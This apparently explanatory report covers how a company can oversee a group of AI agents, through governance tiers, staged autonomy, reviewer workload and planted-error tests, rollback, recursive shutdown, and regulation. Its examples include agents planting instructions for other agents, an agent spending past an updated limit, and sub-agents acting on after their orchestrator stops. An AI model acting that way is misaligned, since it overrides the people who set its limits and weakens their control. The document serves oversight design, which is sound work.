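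Emergence AI's commercial interest is a reason for caution about Nitta's claim that no amount of safeguards inside the model can keep agents predictable. But Nitta also recommends human oversight, narrow permissions and long tests with several models. Akkil and colleagues describe gates as one of four layers, alongside the model's training, governance of the whole group of agents and outside monitoring. So the company's full position is compatible with the other two.

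### How far one company's control reaches

A gate works only where the company can install one. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents share:

| Tier | Example for the insurer | Basis for trust | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | Its own four agents | It knows where every agent came from | The insurer |
| Federated governance | Agents of insurers and garages exchange invoices under a shared contract | The shared rules, and whoever enforces them | Each company for its own agents; the group or platform for what passes between them |
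| Open environment | An unknown agent contacts the insurer through its website | Proof of identity, if there is any | The insurer, for its own agents only |

In the singular tier, the insurer can test the whole pipeline, read every trace and stop every agent. Once a garage's agent joins, the insurer can do this for only part of the system. Reid and colleagues give an example in which a buyer's agent orders coffee from a supplier's agent. Both agents read the same record, with the quantity 18 and the date 03-07-2026, but the buyer's agent interprets it as 18 bags on 7 March and the supplier's agent interprets it as 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent could still pass all of its own company's tests. The two companies have to agree on units and date formats to prevent this mistake, and they can find similar ones by testing their agents together.

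Mistakes between companies are also harder to reverse. The insurer can correct its own database, but it needs the garage's cooperation to recover a payment. A shared contract can allow time to correct mistakes, for example with a waiting period before a transaction becomes final.

An open environment has no such contract. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, and to limit what their own agents can do. They cite Riegler and Gautam, who found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

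The tiers help a company see which controls it can't apply by itself. For example, an insurer can't keep a promise to "monitor all agents" in a federated system without the other members. But the boundaries between tiers are less stable than they appear in the table. Reid and colleagues write that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, yet they also warn that customers may send agents to a service designed for people. The insurer could then be dealing with unknown agents without choosing to, or even noticing.

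Each company using the framework also chooses its own controls and decides whether they are enough, so the framework is more useful for finding gaps in a plan than for judging whether a pipeline is ready for July.

### Autonomy in stages

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement, from most to least. At the first level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent and a person work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps or after failures. At the fourth, the agent acts alone, and people may audit its work afterwards. Under staged autonomy, a company moves a task towards the fourth level as the evidence improves.

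The framework includes an example from Dayos, an automation company that replaced its own system for IT requests with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. The user confirms the result, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer has to approve it. The remaining 10%, including security changes, is the highest-risk tier.

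Dayos based these levels on the possible harm. The insurer could also base them on the pipeline's record. Suppose it is considering letting the agents pay claims of up to 7,500 dollars on their own, and receives five claims a day between the old limit and the new one. In six months it will have 900 proposals from the agents to compare with people's decisions. If it finds no serious error among them, it can expect at most about three in the next 900. The comparison is fair only if people decide before they see the agents' proposals. Otherwise they may simply agree with the agents.

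Of the three approaches, only staged autonomy produces evidence about the quality of ordinary decisions, such as whether a settlement is fair. Its weakness is that it depends on people having enough time and attention.

### When review runs out of people

The number of reviewers a company needs at any moment is

$$R = \frac{N \times a \times s}{3600}$$

where $N$ is the number of agents, $a$ is the number of actions each agent takes per hour, and $s$ is the number of seconds a person needs to review one action. With 50 agents taking 40 actions an hour, there are 2,000 actions to review. At 30 seconds each, that comes to 16.7 hours of work every hour, so the company needs 17 reviewers who never take a break. If the agents run day and night and the reviewers work 40 hours a week, it needs about 70 people.

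A reviewer may be able to check in thirty seconds that a payment matches the proposal, but can't read the invoice, the policy and the photographs in that time. If a proper review takes three minutes, the company needs 100 reviewers working at once, and it may then have little reason to use agents.

The company could reduce the load by having people review only the riskiest 5% of actions. At three minutes per action, five reviewers are enough. But the company needs a way to choose that 5%, and errors in the other 95% go through unless a random audit finds them. Reviewers could also approve plans instead of single actions, an option Reid and colleagues mention for agents with broad jobs. If each of the 50 agents submits one plan an hour and a review takes ten minutes, the company needs nine reviewers. It also needs a gate or some other check to make sure the agents follow the approved plans.

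IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent once a company uses them at scale. It recommends human approval at selected points, such as before irreversible actions, and regular audits to check whether the oversight still works.

### Automation bias and planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and stop forming one's own view. It can develop when errors are rare. If 0.5% of actions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 120 actions an hour will see an error about once every 100 minutes, and would be right 99.5% of the time by approving everything without looking. Repeated requests also cause fatigue, and Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work.

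If reviewers reject 0.2% of actions, either the agents make very few errors or the reviewers miss many of them. To find out which, the company can plant known errors, as it would to test an LLM judge. Suppose it plants 50 and the reviewers catch 20, or 40%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, and all their rejections are correct, the true error rate is 0.2% divided by 0.4, or 0.5%. At 2,000 actions an hour, the agents make about ten errors an hour, and the reviewers miss about six of them.

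With only 50 planted errors, the estimate is rough, and the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 0.8%. The test may also overstate the share of real errors that reviewers catch. The company has to make sure the software cancels any planted payment that a reviewer approves, or the test itself will cause bad payments.

Reid and colleagues suggest a second test that uses real cases. Reviewers judge some past cases with as much time as they need, and the company then compares the share of errors they catch with the share they catch under their normal workload. If they catch 90% with enough time but 40% under their normal workload, the problem is workload more than skill.

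They also recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. The company would track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how many planted errors they catch. When the load passes the limit, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This is hard because a manager has to accept slower work on a day when nothing has visibly gone wrong. Leaving some decisions entirely to people also helps them keep their skills.

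### Rollback and shutdown

A reviewer who finds a serious error needs the power not only to reject an action but also to roll the system back, which means returning it to a saved state in which it worked properly. If the insurer finds that an invented exemption for Northside Motors entered the notes in April, it can restore the copy from the end of March, but it will lose every useful note written since then unless it can separate the good notes from the bad.

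Restoring the notes doesn't recover any money. The insurer could hold each payment for 24 hours before the bank sends it, so that a rollback could cancel the last day's payments, but every customer would wait a day longer. The restored system also needs a quick test, because notes from March may not work properly with finance software from June.

Shutting down a group of agents is harder than stopping one. Suppose an orchestrator starts 12 sub-agents to recheck old claims, and the insurer stops the orchestrator because it is reopening the wrong ones. The sub-agents may keep reopening claims with nothing supervising them. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that receives a stop signal passes it on to every agent it started, and those agents do the same.

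A crashed orchestrator can't pass on a signal, so Reid and colleagues also suggest a time limit after which each sub-agent stops by itself, and a cap on how many can run at once. With a ten-minute limit, an abandoned sub-agent could do harm for at most ten more minutes. The insurer can also cancel the agents' access to the finance software, which works even if an agent ignores every signal.

Changes to an agent's permissions have to reach it while it is working. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend 20,000 dollars, then corrects the limit to 10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than 10,000 dollars. A gate that checked the current limit before each purchase would have blocked the deal.

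The insurer should practise a shutdown before it needs one. It could stop a copy of the pipeline during a busy day, check whether any agent is still acting, and then restart the copy. The restart matters because a payment agent that stopped after sending a payment but before recording it might send the same payment again.

### Who has to monitor

Official guidance increasingly covers groups of agents, but little of it is binding. IMDA warns that tests of individual agents can't predict behaviour that emerges when several work together. Stephenson Harwood's *Launch of new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary of the framework's first version, says the framework recommends testing the whole workflow and the multi-agent system, then rolling the system out gradually and monitoring it continuously. These recommendations are close to what the insurer needs, but they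 are voluntary.

The US standards agency NIST launched a programme in February 2026 to develop standards for agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists testing and assurance among the programme's themes and expects it may lead to later guidance. In a separate project, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, NIST plans one set of security controls for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. (The name follows an executive order that tells US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) As of 20 October 2026, NIST had published an outline for predictive AI but listed no draft for multi-agent systems. The project focuses on protecting information and users from security failures, so even the finished controls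 may not address an unfair settlement.

The EU's AI Act creates legal duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. A provider, the company that develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies with the Act. A deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's operation, assign oversight to competent people and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A company that builds a system for its own use can be both provider and deployer.

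These duties do not apply yet. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples, so the later date may apply to some robots.

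Of these rules and recommendations, Article 72 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement to observe several agents together. It requires a provider's monitoring to include, "where relevant", an analysis of the system's interaction with other AI systems. It doesn't specify a joint test or how long the agents must be monitored together. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling motor claims. So even if the insurer operated in the EU, these rules would probably not require it to monitor its four agents as a group.
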